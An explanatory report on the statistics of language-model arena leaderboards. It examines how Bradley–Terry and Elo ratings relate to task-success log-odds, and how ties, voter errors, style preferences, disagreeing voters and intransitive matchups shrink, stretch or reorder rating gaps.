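# Why human preference ratings of language models diverge from their rates of task success

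## What is a preference rating, and what does it assume?

A preference rating is a single number that sums up how often people prefer one language model's answers to those of other models. It is calculated from votes collected on an arena, a platform that shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and records which one the user prefers. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which opened in the spring of 2023. It had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

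AI companies cite these ratings, but a more direct way to measure a model's capability is to give it tasks with checkable results and count how many it completes. The two measures agree only partly. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then tested the assistants on a set of benchmarks and in an arena with human voters. Benchmark progress and human ratings correlated at 0.73, but the assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, ranked eighth of ten with the voters. Whether such a result counts against the ratings depends on how they are produced.

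### From a prompt to a leaderboard

A visitor to Arena types a prompt. The platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side, with the models' names hidden. The visitor can keep chatting with both models until one is clearly better. The standard interface offers four votes: A, B, "tie" and "both are bad". A vote for A or B is a decisive vote. The names appear only afterwards, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after seeing the names do not affect the rankings. The platform also discards conversations in which a model reveals its name or its maker's.

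The visitor picks the better of two answers instead of giving each a mark out of ten. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that it would be hard to hold so many users to one grading standard, and that picking the better answer doesn't require one. The same reasoning applies if the judge (whoever compares the two answers) is a language model. A human judge on an arena is also called a voter.

Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a public model is sampled for battles more often the higher its rating is and the less certain that rating is, and it needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. The rating calculation reweights the votes so that this uneven sampling does not bias the result. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turns 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models. Votes from these battles have also counted since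 May 2026. Users pick A or B or skip, and Arena discards the skips, so these votes include no ties.

A program computes one strength per model from the votes, choosing the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. This method is called maximum likelihood. With two models the calculation is simple. If A took 640 of 1,000 votes, the best gap between their strengths is the one that predicts a 64% share for A. With 427 models, the program has to find all the strengths at once. Most pairs have little or no direct evidence, so much of what the leaderboard implies about any two models comes from comparisons with other models.

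The public sees the ratings as a ranked list. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first at 1,527, Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520, and Claude Opus 4.7 tenth at 1,501.

### Odds, log-odds and the Elo scale

If A wins a vote against B with probability p, the odds on A are p/(1−p). A probability of 64% gives odds of 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.58. A 50% chance gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a 36% chance gives log-odds of −0.58, the negative of the value for 64%. Log-odds have no upper limit. Going from 50% to 64% raises the log-odds by 0.58, and so does going from 90.9% to 94.7%, although the second increase is much smaller in percentage points.

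The Bradley–Terry model is the simplest way to turn strengths into log-odds. It gives every competitor one strength s and sets

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and its formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of 7 December 2023, Arena switched from online Elo, a closely related method, to a single Bradley–Terry fit over all votes. Online Elo adjusts ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight, but most language models do not get better or worse between games.

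The look of the numbers still comes from chess. On the Elo scale the formula reads

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Since the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, one logit is 400/2.303, or 173.7 points.

| Rating gap (points) | Expected share of votes for the higher model | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
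| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 | 1.15 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 | 2.30 |

The expected share counts a tie as half a vote for each model, so if some votes are ties, a higher-rated model with an expected share of 64% should win fewer than 64 votes in 100 outright.

Under this formula, the 7-point gap between first and second place on the leaderboard means the leader should get 51.0% of the votes between them, and the 26-point gap between first and tenth means 53.7%. A second copy of the leaderboard from the same month includes Arena's margins of error. It rates the top model 1526±10 and the next 1522±5, so their order is uncertain. The lowest-rated model on that list is at 953, and the leader's 573-point advantage means it should get about 96% of the votes between them.

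Only differences between ratings carry meaning, because adding 1,000 to every rating, or subtracting it, leaves every predicted vote the same. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the step that multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 "purely cosmetic". Percentages of a rating are therefore meaningless. The model at 953 is not "62% as good" as the one at 1526, since subtracting 1,000 from both would give −47 and 526, and the percentage would be negative. Ratings from two separate fits can't be compared for the same reason. A demonstration in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the package that computes the leaderboard, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124 on one public set of votes. The small model Granite 4.1 8B has 1,305 on the November 2026 leaderboard, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks far above it there.

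### The assumptions

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model one strength, which holds for every prompt and every date. This is a drastic simplification, since a full table of results between 427 models has 90,951 entries, one per pair, and Bradley–Terry has to reproduce them all from 426 free numbers. A model may well write better code than verse, and its rating then depends on the mix of prompts that users type. That mix changes over time. For example, the votes that Arena began to count in May 2026 lean towards coding and towards longer, harder prompts. Companies can also change a hosted model without changing its name. For this reason LMSYS, which ran the platform at the time, rated the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separately, at 1201 and 1152. That gap predicts that the older version would win 57% of votes between the two. LMSYS could not tell whether voters really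 preferred the older version or whether the crowd and the opponents had changed in between.

The rating also assumes additivity: the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Suppose A takes 64% of votes against B, and B takes 64% against C. Then A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, so A must lead C by 200 and take 76%. Transitivity is a much weaker condition, requiring only that A take more than half. Fang and colleagues discuss a condition in between, strong stochastic transitivity, under which A must do at least as well against C as in the better of the two shorter matchups, so at least 64%. If real voters gave A 66% against C, the three matchups would still agree on the order, but additivity would fail. The fitted ratings would then be a compromise that matches none of the three matchups exactly. The ranking can still be right in such a case,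 but the sizes of the gaps will be wrong. Comparisons between models that have never been paired depend on additivity more than on any other assumption. Almost certainly no voter has seen the leader of November 2026 next to the model rated 953, and the figure of 96% rests on a long chain of matchups between them.

The fit also counts every vote the same, as if all voters shown the same two models had the same chance of picking A. But the crowd is mixed. In the first 240,000 votes, 77% of the conversations were in English and the rest were spread over more than a hundred languages. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the view that their votes are arbitrary. This addresses careless voting, but not differences in what careful voters want. If the crowd consists of several groups, each with its own strengths for the models, the pooled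 votes follow an average of several Bradley–Terry models, which is generally not itself a Bradley–Terry model.

The formula accepts only wins and losses, so ties need a rule. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Huang and colleagues, who modelled their ratings on Arena's, scored "both are bad" votes the same way. This rule treats every tie as a report that the two answers were equally good. In the first round of the *RSI Arena* study, 288 of the 1,291 votes that passed the checks (22%) had no winner.

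Finally, the votes should depend only on the quality of the answers. But Arena found that in battles that grow out of one-model chats, users leaned towards the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both effects when it fits the ratings, so that they do not count towards a model's strength. It handles length and formatting in a similar way, which it calls style control.

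A narrow margin of error is not evidence that any of these assumptions hold. One Anthropic model in the November list has a rating of 1503±3, based on 84,375 votes. Chiang and colleagues point out that the method behind such intervals stays valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. But the interval then describes the strength that best fits the votes under a wrong model. More votes narrow the interval without making the Bradley–Terry model any more accurate.

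### Task success, and why the two scales might agree

A model succeeds at a task if its result passes a check that doesn't depend on anyone's preference. For example, its program passes the tests, or its calculation gives the right number. Chiang and colleagues similarly divide benchmarks into those that score answers against a ground truth and those that rely on human preference. They add that for many complex tasks a ground truth is hard to establish or does not exist. Arena users often ask for things like wedding speeches, which have no test suite, so part of what their votes measure has no corresponding measure of task success.

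When task success can be checked, the success rate can be converted to log-odds. If model A completes 90% of a set of tasks and model B completes 80%, their log-odds of success are 2.20 and 1.39. The gap of 0.81 equals 141 Elo points. If ratings and task success were on the same scale, A would get about 69% of the votes against B.

There are some reasons to hope that gaps in preference ratings match gaps in task success. People who ask for code presumably want it to work, so they should prefer the answer that runs. Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with the judgements of expert raters. Both measures also use the same unit, which at least makes the question precise, though the exact conditions under which the gaps would match require a separate derivation.

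Preference ratings can fail to match task success in two ways, which people often confuse. If a third model, C, completes half the tasks, then A stands 382 Elo points above C in task success, and B stands 241 above C. An arena might rank B first, ahead of A, which gets the order wrong. Or it might place A only 190 points above C and B only 120 above C, which gets the order right but makes each gap about half as large as it is in task success. This second failure is called compression, and a reader who looks only at the ranks would miss it.

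## When would a rating gap equal a gap in task-success log-odds?

The two scales match exactly in one idealised arena, where every prompt is a task with a checkable result. Model A completes a share pA of the tasks and model B a share pB, and their successes are independent. The judge always votes for the correct answer when there is exactly one, and otherwise calls a tie. The program that fits the ratings discards ties.

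A then wins a vote when it succeeds and B fails, which happens on a share pA(1−pB) of the tasks. B wins on a share pB(1−pA). So

odds that A wins a decisive vote = pA(1−pB) / (pB(1−pA)).

The right-hand side is A's odds of success, pA/(1−pA), divided by B's odds of success, pB/(1−pB). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log-odds that A beats B = logit(pA) − logit(pB).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each language model's task-success log-odds as its strength. Additivity holds automatically, and a rating gap of 174 points corresponds to a gap of one logit in task success for any pair.

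*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) derives the same formula from a sudden-death shoot-out. Two teams each take one shot per round, and the contest ends when one scores and the other misses. Rounds in which both score or both miss change nothing, like the discarded ties. The paper also analyzes a longer contest, which a team wins by getting r successes ahead. This raises the odds of winning to the power r, which multiplies every log-odds gap by r. The result could matter on Arena, where visitors can keep chatting until one model is clearly better. If they waited until one model was two tasks ahead, rating gaps would be twice the gaps in task-success log-odds. Rating gaps can therefore be too large as well as too small, even with a judge who never makes a mistake.

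### Why task difficulty cancels

Prompts differ in difficulty, so a single success rate per model hides a lot. The Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse exams and questionnaires, gives each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty, and sets

log-odds that A completes a task = A's ability − the task's difficulty.

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If the task is two logits easier, the chance is 88%. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which language models both write and solve mathematics problems, uses the Rasch model to rate the solvers. It treats each attempt as a match between a solver and a problem, which the solver wins by answering correctly.

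If A and B attempt the same task, its difficulty lowers both log-odds by the same amount and drops out of the difference:

(A's ability − difficulty) − (B's ability − difficulty) = A's ability − B's ability.

Suppose A has ability 1 and B has ability 0. On an easy task with difficulty −2, A alone succeeds 11.4% of the time and B alone 4.2%. On a hard task with difficulty +2, the figures are 23.7% and 8.7%. The hard task produces about twice as many decisive votes, but A wins 73.1% of them on either task, which corresponds to a gap of one logit. In the ideal arena, the mix of easy and hard prompts therefore doesn't affect the rating gap.

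This link between the two models is well known in statistics. Hamilton and colleagues credit it to a 1978 paper by Andrich. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, apply it to pairs of exam questions, rather than pairs of test-takers, to measure the questions' difficulty. They pair up questions that the same person answered and discard the pairs where the person got both right or both wrong. The remaining pairs follow a Bradley–Terry model of the questions in which the person's ability cancels out.

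Besides a perfect judge, the cancellation requires that A's success be independent of B's for given abilities and a given difficulty. But two models with similar training data may share blind spots that a difficulty score does not capture. The log-odds of success must also rise with ability at the same rate on every task. The two-parameter model, a common extension of the Rasch model, multiplies (ability − difficulty) by a slope that varies from task to task. A one-logit difference in ability then becomes two logits on a task with slope 2 and half a logit on a task with slope 0.5, so the rating gap again depends on the mix of prompts.

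### One pair of models

The examples from here on apply these formulas to invented success rates and voters. Their results were calculated for this report, not measured in any arena.

Suppose A completes 99% of tasks and B completes 90%. Their odds of success are 99 to 1 and 9 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 11, so the true gap in task success is 2.40 logits, or 417 points. If the two models succeed independently, the tasks divide as follows:

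| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 9.9% |
| Only B succeeds | 0.9% |
| Both succeed | 89.1% |
| Both fail | 0.1% |

Only 10.8% of the tasks separate the models, and the ideal judge gives A 11 out of every 12 of those votes.

The result depends heavily on independence. The two success rates fix the difference between the first two rows at 9 percentage points, but not their ratio. If B almost never succeeded where A failed, the rows might be 9.1% and 0.1%. A would then win 91 to 1 and lead by 784 points. If the two models never failed on the same task, the rows would be 10% and 1%, and A would lead by 400. A perfect judge could therefore produce any gap of 400 points or more from the same two success rates.

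### Counting ties as half wins

Suppose the program keeps the ties and counts each as half a win for both models, as LMSYS did. A gets its 9.9% of outright wins plus half of the 89.2% that end in ties, or 54.5% in total. The general formula is

A's share = ½ + ½(pA − pB).

A share of 54.5% corresponds to a lead of 31 points, less than a tenth of the true gap of 417 points, even though the judge made no mistakes.

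The reason is that this share depends only on the difference between the success rates in percentage points. Log-odds also depend on where on the scale the difference falls:

| A completes | B completes | True gap (points) | Gap with half-win ties (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 70 | 35 |
| 90% | 80% | 141 | 35 |
| 99% | 90% | 417 | 31 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 402 | 3 |

For two models with nearly equal success rates around p, the rating gap is about 2p(1−p) times the true gap in log-odds. That factor is 0.5 when both models complete about 50% of tasks, 0.18 at 90%, and 0.02 at 99%, so ratings compress the gap far more when both models complete nearly every task. The model that completes more tasks still gets more than 50% of the preferences, so it is still rated higher.

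This calculation requires a judge who is always right on tasks that only one model completes and calls a tie on all the others. With such a judge, A's share of outright wins minus B's equals pA − pB, whether or not the two models' successes are independent.

Real voters call far fewer ties than the judge in this example. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 30–40% of the votes in three arena datasets were draws. Two equally able models would both succeed or both fail at least half the time if their successes were independent, and more often if they struggled with the same tasks. Unless most pairs in those datasets were very unequal, voters must have named a winner on many prompts where a checker would have scored the two answers the same or had nothing to check.

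The half-win rule distorts rating gaps less if ties are rarer and equally common for every pair. If 35% of votes are ties, a model that wins 64% of the decisive votes leads by 100 points on those votes alone. Counting each tie as half a win lowers its score to 59.1% and its lead to 64 points. Other moderate gaps shrink by nearly the same factor.

A correlation between two sets of ratings can't reveal this kind of shrinkage, because it would be just as high if every gap in one set were two-thirds of the corresponding gap in the other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) fits ratings to 1,795,852 battles, counting ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes as half wins, then refits them to the decisive votes alone. The two sets correlate at 0.999, which is good evidence that the tie rule hardly affects the order of the models or their relative spacing, but not that it leaves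 the size of the gaps unchanged.

### A judge who sometimes picks the wrong answer

Dropping ties avoids the compression caused by counting them as half wins. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena compar:IA, fits its ratings only to decisive votes. But the ideal formula also requires those votes to be correct.

Go back to the pair at 99% and 90%, drop the ties, and suppose that the judge picks the wrong answer on 20% of the tasks that separate the models. An ideal judge would have given A 91.7% of these votes. This judge gives A 80% of that, or 73.3%, plus 1.7% by mistake on tasks where only B succeeded. The total is 75%, which means odds of 3 to 1 and a lead of 191 points in place of 417. In general, if q is the share an ideal judge would give A and e is the error rate,

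A's share = e + (1 − 2e)q.

If the program also counted ties as half wins, A's share would fall to 52.7% and its lead to 19 points.

If voters err 20% of the time, no model can win more than 80% of the votes against another, so the rating gap in any matchup can't exceed 241 points. Small gaps shrink to about 60% of their true size (1 − 2e, where e is the error rate). For example, the 70-point gap between models with success rates of 60% and 50% becomes 42 points, and larger gaps shrink by a greater fraction.

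Because the shrinkage is uneven, the gaps are no longer additive. Suppose a third model, C, completes half the tasks. In task success, A leads B by 417 points and B leads C by 382, so A leads C by 798 (the figures are rounded). With this judge, the votes between A and B imply a gap of 191 points and those between B and C a gap of 182, a total of 373, but the direct votes between A and C imply a gap of only 234. No set of three ratings can fit all three gaps, so the gap between A and C on the leaderboard would depend on how often users saw each pair.

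Voter errors don't change the order of the models as long as the error rate is below 50% and is the same whichever model is right. One-sided errors can reverse it. Take the pair at 60% and 50%, where A wins 60% of the decisive votes from an ideal judge. Suppose A's correct programs look more complicated than B's, and voters reject some of them for this reason but never reject a correct program by B. If they reject more than one in six of A's programs that should have won, B comes out ahead.

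### Style on tasks that do not separate the models

Voters can also pick a winner when both answers are correct, because one is better laid out, more thorough or friendlier. Suppose the judge still always picks the correct answer when there is only one, but otherwise votes on style and never calls a tie. For the pair at 99% and 90%, the judge would then vote on style in 89.2% of the tasks.

If style favours neither model, A gets half of those votes on top of its 9.9%, for a total of 54.5%. This gives A a lead of 31 points, the same as when ties count as half a win. This arena has no ties, so it makes no difference whether the program drops them.

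Now suppose that style favours B by 60 to 40. A wins 40% of the 89.2%, which is 35.7%, plus its 9.9%, for a total of 45.6%. B now leads by 31 rating points, even though the judge always rewarded success on the tasks where success differed.

A style preference of 55 to 45 would be enough to cancel A's advantage. For the pair at 60% and 50%, where the models' outcomes differ on half of the tasks, a preference of exactly 60 to 40 cancels it. For a pair at 99.9% and 99%, about 50.5 to 49.5 is enough. As models get better at the tasks users bring, success can decide the vote on fewer of them, so smaller differences in style can change the ranking.

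Style can also create a rating gap between models that succeed equally often. If both models complete 90% of tasks and style favours one by 60 to 40, that model leads by 57 points. This lead depends more on how consistently judges prefer one style than on how much better that style is. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *fev-bench*, where they compare forecasting models by the share of tasks on which one has the smaller error. They point out that this win rate is insensitive to the size of the differences. In an arena, if A's wording were always slightly clearer than B's and every voter noticed, A would win every vote between two correct answers.

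Style control could correct only part of this. If it removed B's style advantage completely, A would again get 54.5% of the votes and rank above B, but the gap would be only 31 points, far below 417, because most votes would still come from tasks that both models completed. A style term like the one in *What Wins a Vote?* also adds the same amount to the log-odds of every vote with a given difference in presentation. In this example, style decides some votes completely and has no effect on others, so a single term can only approximate its effect.

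### Averaging over voters who disagree

The examples so far have used a single judge. An arena pools many people's votes, which can shrink a rating gap even if each person's votes follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

Suppose half the voters see A ahead by 3 logits and the other half see B ahead by 1, so the average gap is 1 logit in A's favour. Suppose also that this average equals the true gap in task success. The first half gives A 95.3% of its votes and the second half gives A 26.9%. A's pooled share is 61.1%, which is a gap of 0.45 logits. The leaderboard would show a gap of 78 points instead of 174.

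The average of the probabilities is lower than the probability at the average gap because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens out towards 0% and 100%. A's fans are 2 logits above the average gap, which raises their share for A from 73% to 95%. The other voters are 2 logits below it, which lowers their share from 73% to 27%. The fans' 22-point gain only partly offsets the other voters' 46-point loss.

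If the gaps that different voters see follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, there is a convenient approximation:

pooled gap ≈ average gap / √(1 + 0.35s²).

The formula comes from medical statistics. *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data* gives it for patients who differ in their underlying chance of an outcome, with c² in place of 0.35, where c = 16√3/(15π). It works because the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model is very close to the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, and averaging a normal cumulative curve over normally distributed shifts gives another, less steep one. A spread of 1 logit between voters shrinks a gap to 86% of its size, 2 logits to 65%, and 3 logits to 49%.

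Chess ratings already use a similar correction. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the Glicko-2 system shrinks the rating gap by a factor of 1/√(1 + 3φ²/π²) when calculating the expected result of a game, where φ is the uncertainty in the opponent's rating. Since 3/π² is about 0.30, this is nearly the same formula, with uncertainty about one player in place of disagreement between voters.

The approximation depends on a normal distribution, so it could be badly wrong when voters split into camps. *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* states this dependence when it uses the approximation for differences between survey areas. The two camps of voters in the example have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and the formula predicts a gap of 0.65, but the exact gap is 0.45.

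An uneven split among voters can reverse the order of two models. Suppose 30% of voters see A ahead by 6 logits and 70% see B ahead by 1. The average gap is 1.1 logits in A's favour, but A gets only 48.8% of the votes, so B ranks higher. That order isn't obviously wrong, since most voters prefer B. Whether A should rank higher depends on whether strong preferences should count for more than weak ones.

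These figures assume that each voter perceives a fixed gap between the two models in a pair and that the same mix of voters judges every pair. If coding models were judged mostly by programmers and chat models mostly by everyone else, the shrinkage would differ from pair to pair.

### The same shrinkage in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are also averages. Suppose A and B have the same Rasch abilities as before, 1 and 0, and that half of a benchmark's tasks have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty +2. B completes 88.1% of the easy tasks and 11.9% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 50%. A completes 95.3% and 26.9%, for an overall rate of 61.1%. The gap is 1 logit on every task, but the log-odds of the overall success rates differ by only 0.45.

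These are the same numbers as for the divided voters, because A's log-odds on the two kinds of task are +3 and −1. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* explains that the discrepancy arises because a population-wide odds ratio averages the probabilities before converting them to odds. Statisticians call the log odds ratio non-collapsible for this reason. According to *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022), the pooled log odds ratio is closer to zero than the log odds ratio within groups, even if every group has the same one.

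The same successes and failures can therefore give very different gaps. If an ideal judge votes on these tasks and the program drops ties, A leads by 174 points. If the program counts ties as half wins, A leads by 39 points. Converting the two benchmark scores to log-odds gives a gap of 78 points. Someone who compared the 174 with the 78 might conclude that voters exaggerate the difference between the models, although the judge only reported which answers were correct.

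Difficulty varies a great deal within real benchmarks. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can choose the right maintenance action for industrial equipment, and it generates many questions from each maintenance rule. If all questions were equally hard for a given model, few rules would have success rates far from that model's average. For every model, the share of rules on which it answered at least 90% of questions correctly was higher than equal difficulty would produce, by a median factor of 10.2.

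The gap in log-odds also depends on how a benchmark weights its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77.4% of the *DiagnosticIQ* questions correctly and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 76.6%, a gap of 8 points on the Elo scale. If each of the 16 types of equipment gets equal weight, the scores become 73.5% and 70.8%, and the gap grows to 23 points. Neither gap is statistically secure, because answers to questions from the same rule are so strongly correlated that the 5,180 questions contain about as much information as 130 independent ones. But even with unlimited data, the two weightings could give different gaps.

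The order of the models is less sensitive to such choices. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) in effect ran arenas with an answer key as the judge. They had 20 models attempt four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, 80 times per problem, and counted a win whenever one model was right and the other wrong. On the hardest set, HMMT'25, Bradley–Terry ratings put all 20 models in the same order as their average accuracy. The researchers caution that the two orders can differ in other cases, and they compared ranks, not the sizes of gaps.

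Comparing the sizes of gaps requires specifying which tasks count towards "task success", how they are weighted, and whether the gap is between overall success rates or between abilities on the same task. If only decisive votes determine the ratings, the natural counterpart of a rating gap is the difference in Rasch ability, because the ideal judge would recover it from prompts of mixed difficulty. Overall success rates are easier to find, but they can hide compression. In the example above, an arena that put A 78 points ahead of B would appear to agree perfectly with the benchmark, even though its voters had missed more than half of the difference in ability.

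## What do intransitive matchups do to a rating?

Additivity is the strictest of several ways in which votes on different pairs of language models can be consistent with each other. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, define three looser conditions: weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A takes 70% of the votes against B, and B takes 60% against C. Each condition then requires something different of the votes between A and C:

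| Condition | A's share against C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60%, the smaller of the other two shares |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70%, the larger of the other two shares |
| Additivity | exactly 77.8% |

The last figure comes from multiplying the odds along the chain. The product of 7/3 and 3/2 is 3.5, and odds of 3.5 to 1 mean a share of 77.8%.

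If A got only 45% against C, the three models would form a cycle, and no ranking would agree with all three majorities. If A got 55%, 65% or 75%, there would be no cycle, but additivity would still fail. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that Arena votes between versions of the same model are more one-sided than the models' ratings imply.

### A pure cycle

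Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time, with equally many votes on each pair. All three models get the same rating, so the formula predicts 50% for every matchup, even though each matchup on its own would imply a gap of 70 points.

This happens because maximum-likelihood ratings make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows for Elo. In the cycle, each model wins 60% of its votes against one opponent and 40% against the other, so it wins half of its votes overall, which only equal ratings predict.

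Cycles also occur in real contests. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the results of eight Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. The ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three matchups.

### Transitive votes that are not additive

Suppose the log-odds are 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C, and 1.0 for A over C. The corresponding vote shares are 69%, 69% and 73%, so the votes satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. But if the log-odds were additive, they would be 1.6 for A over C, a share of 83%.

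A simple way to find a compromise is least squares, which chooses the ratings that minimise the sum of squared differences between fitted and observed log-odds. If every pair counts equally, each model's rating is its average log-odds against all three models, with a zero for the matchup against itself:

- A: (0 + 0.8 + 1.0)/3 = 0.6
- B: (−0.8 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0
- C: (−1.0 − 0.8 + 0)/3 = −0.6

| Pair | Log-odds in the votes | Fitted log-odds | Gap in points, votes and fit |
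|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 139 and 104 |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 139 and 104 |
| A over C | 1.0 | 1.2 | 174 and 208 |

The fit shrinks two of the gaps by a quarter and stretches the third by a fifth. If the log-odds of A over C were 2.2 instead of 1.0, the fitted gaps would be 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0, so the fit would stretch the two short gaps and shrink the long one. Intransitivity and other failures of additivity can therefore shrink or stretch a gap, and readers can't tell which from the ratings alone. Counting ties as half wins, by contrast, pulls gaps towards zero.

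Maximum likelihood gives a slightly different compromise, with gaps of 0.61, 0.61 and 1.22 when each pair has the same number of votes. Okahara and colleagues explain that it fits the win probabilities as closely as possible, and these are a curved function of the log-odds, so it does not exactly recover the least-squares ratings.

### Splitting the votes into ratings and cycles

The log-odds in the votes exceed those from the least-squares fit by 0.2 for each of three matchups: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Taken alone, these differences form a pure cycle in which each model beats the next 55% of the time.

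The same thing happens with any number of models. By the Hodge decomposition theorem, a full table of pairwise log-odds splits in exactly one way into a part made of rating differences and a cyclic remainder. The remainder averages to zero for each model, so it does not affect the least-squares ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues use the theorem to work out when Elo can predict every matchup correctly. For any three models A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A must sum to zero. They call this sum the curl, and in the example it is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6.

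*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) explains the same condition in terms of betting. The three results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must together be as likely as the three opposite results, or a gambler could expect to profit by betting around the loop. In the 60% cycle, the first set has a probability of 21.6% and the second 6.4%.

The size of the cyclic remainder measures how far the votes are from being additive. In the example, the squared log-odds in the votes add up to 2.28, of which the ratings account for 2.16 and the cycle for 0.12. The cycle is only 5% of the total, but the fitted gap between A and B is wrong by a quarter, so a good overall fit is weak evidence that any particular gap is right.

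*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the rating part of this split to define scores for language models even where the Bradley–Terry model does not hold. Each score can be interpreted as a language model's average log-odds against the others, but the gap between two scores can differ from the log-odds in a direct matchup between those two models.

### When the order is wrong too

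Even if the votes are transitive, the ratings can put the models in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, construct examples with three players, in which the first narrowly beats the other two and the second beats the third by a wide margin.

Suppose A takes 52% of the votes against B and 52% against C, while B takes 90% against C. With 100 votes per pair, A wins 104 votes in total and B wins 138. When every pair has equally many votes, the fitted order follows total wins, so B ranks first, entirely because of its large win over C. B's rating is 85 points higher than A's, which predicts that B would take 62% of the votes against A, but it takes only 48%.

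*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder case with three agents and five events. One agent beats each of the others in most events, but Elo gives it the same rating as an agent that beats only one opponent.

Strong stochastic transitivity rules out such mistakes if every pair has the same number of votes. Under it, if A beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every other model, so A can't have fewer wins in total. Bertrand's games satisfy only moderate transitivity, since A does worse against C than B does. Even under strong transitivity, the gaps between ratings can be the wrong size, as the example with log-odds of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0 shows. If some pairs have more votes than others, the order can be wrong too.

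### How the choice of pairs changes a gap

In the earlier example with log-odds of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, the fitted gap between A and C is 1.6 if users never compare the two directly, because the only evidence about that pair is then the chain through B. The gap is 1.0 if users compare A and C directly and no chain through B links them.

| Pairs that users judge | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
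| A–B and B–C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B–C and A–C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All three equally | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The voters' preferences are the same in every row, but A's lead over C ranges from 174 to 278 points and B's lead over C from 35 to 139.

If users judge all three pairs, the gap between A and C lies between the direct result and the result of the chain. Suppose they judge A against C w times as often as each of the other two pairs. Least squares, with each pair weighted by its number of votes, then gives

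fitted gap of A over C = (1.0w + 0.8)/(w + 0.5).

For w = 0.1 the gap is 1.5, and for w = 10 it is 1.03.

*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the log-odds are not additive, at least two ways of choosing the pairs lead to different final ratings. It also proves that each way of choosing pairs leads to exactly one set of ratings, provided that matchups connect all the players. A leaderboard will therefore always produce ratings, but they won't show that a different choice of pairs would have changed them. In the 60% cycle, if users never saw A and C together, A would lead C by 141 points. That lead predicts a 69% share for A against C, but A would actually get 40%.

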